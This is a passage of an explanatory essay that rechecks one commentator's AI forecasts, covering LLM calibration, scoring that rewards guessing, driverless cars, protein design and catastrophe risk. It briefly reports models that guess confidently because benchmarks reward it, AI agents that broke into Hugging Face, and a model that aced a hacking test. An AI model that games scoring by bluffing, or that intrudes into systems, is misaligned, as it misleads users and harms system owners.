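An LLM does produce numbers of roughly the kind Jordan wants. At every step it calculates a probability for each possible next word, and researchers can check whether the answers it gives an 80% probability are right 80% of the time. A model that passes this check is well calibrated.

The usual measure groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. Suppose a model gives 60 answers with 90% confidence, of which 45 (75%) are right, and 40 answers with 60% confidence, of which 22 (55%) are right. The gaps are 15 and 5 percentage points, and the weighted average is:

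0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 5 = 11 points

OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) applied this measure to multiple-choice exam questions. The gap was 0.7 points after the first stage of training, in which the model learned to predict text. It grew to 7.4 points after the further training that made it a helpful assistant.

Researchers at Apple found a similar pattern in 2025 by asking models the same question many times. If seven answers in ten name Canberra as Australia's capital, the model's implied confidence in Canberra is 70%. On ordinary questions, this figure was fairly reliable for models that had completed only the first stage of training, but later training tended to make it less so. A talk by one of the researchers, Sinead Williamson, led the science writer Marianne Freiberger to look into the subject. In *Talking about truth with ChatGPT* (2025), Freiberger treats the AI answers in search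 results as "vague guidance at best", in effect supplying her own error bars as a user.

The confidence that chatbots state in words can be badly wrong. On *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a collection of very hard academic questions, GPT-4o got about 3% right, and its stated confidence was off by around 90 percentage points. The exam exaggerates the problem, because its organisers kept only questions that leading models had failed. But someone who asks a chatbot a hard question cannot tell whether it is the kind that these models fail.

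Part of the cause is how developers score their models. Adam Kalai and colleagues, mostly at OpenAI, point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is 20% sure therefore gains by guessing. They suggest taking points off for errors. If a wrong answer costs three points, a model that is right with probability p expects to score:

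p − 3 × (1 − p) = 4p − 3

This is above zero only when p is more than 75%, so below that level it is better to admit ignorance. The remedy is a small piece of mechanism design, which suggests that Jordan's economics can be useful to the makers of LLMs. OpenAI's own results show how much models can differ in admitting ignorance. On one set of factual questions, its model o4-mini declined to answer 1% of the time and was wrong 75% of the time. The later GPT-5-thinking-mini declined 52% of the time and was wrong 26% of the time, with almost as many right answers (22% against 24%).

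Jordan's claim is therefore wrong if he means that LLMs contain no information about their own uncertainty. It is reasonable as a complaint about the product, since none of these numbers comes with a guarantee like the 95% interval that PPI provides. The measurements concern models from 2023 to 2025, and the newest models may be better calibrated. Epoch's November study gives some reason to doubt this, because the models in it tended to rate their own output above better work by people.

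### How driverless cars arrived

In 2018 Jordan expected self-driving transport to resemble air-traffic control, with vehicles sharing information and coordinating their movements. American regulators had reserved radio frequencies in 1999 for cars to exchange warnings with one another and with traffic lights. Carmakers and cities used them so little that in 2020 the government reassigned more than half of them to Wi-Fi and similar uses. China has put more effort into connected roads and chose 20 pilot areas for them in 2024.

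Waymo, the service that grew fastest in the United States, uses cars that navigate with their own cameras, radar and laser sensors and a detailed map, and need no roadside transmitters. By the spring of 2025 it was giving more than 250,000 paid rides a week in several cities. Waymo's own researchers found that, over 56.7 million miles without a driver, its cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had on similar roads.

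On this evidence Jordan misjudged the path, but the cars are still part of a coordinated service. Waymo decides centrally which car goes where, and staff respond when a car meets something confusing. A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 exposed a weakness in this arrangement. The cars could treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, and handled more than 7,000 of them that day, but some also sent requests for staff to confirm that it was safe to go. So many requests arrived at once that replies were slow, and stationary cars added to the traffic jams. The staff were a resource that all the cars shared, and Jordan would have told engineers to look there for problems.

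### The artificial chemist, eight years on

DeepMind's protein-folding program fits Jordan's point that engineers need not build an artificial chemist first, but general-purpose models have since begun to do specialised work too. In November 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 had designed new proteins by reasoning and writing code. Laboratory tests found evidence of binding for all five intended targets, and about 11% of the designs worked. Specialised biology models helped supply sequences and choose candidates, so the general-purpose model did not replace them. But models of the same general kind can also prove theorems and draw charts, which an artificial chemist could not have done.

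His point about necessity therefore still holds, but the advice he drew from it is weaker than it was. In 2026 an engineer starting a specialised project from scratch should at least check what a general model can already do.

### What the record changes

Jordan's view of what the field should aim at does not depend on these forecasts, and one comparison favours it. In November 2026, the month of the Riemann proof, Oyelese and colleagues wrote that doctors were still reporting the white spots on fetal scans. Machines could now settle a 167-year-old problem in pure mathematics, but hospitals were still needlessly frightening parents. More capable models may help with that, but their existence alone has not.

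His calm about danger has lost more. The chance of a catastrophe from very capable AI is the product of two others:

chance that machines gain the necessary abilities × chance that they then cause a catastrophe

Suppose someone who trusted Jordan's forecasts had put the first chance at 10% over the next 20 years, and the events of 2026 raise it to 60%. If the second chance is 10%, the risk rises from 1% to 6%. If the second chance is 0.1%, the risk rises from 0.01% to 0.06%, which is still small. A proof about prime numbers is evidence for a higher first chance, but it gives almost no evidence about the second, which depends on what goals the machines have and how well people can control them.

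Jordan's forecast about real-world reasoning has held up best, but even it offers only limited reassurance. Models have improved fastest on tasks where a computer can check the answer, and hacking is one of them, because an attacker either gets in or does not. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a hacking test. Seizing and keeping power over a society would require far more of the open-ended judgement that models lacked in Epoch's tests, which is a real reason to think the models of 2026 could not do it. But the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July did not need to be good at planning research or designing a graph.
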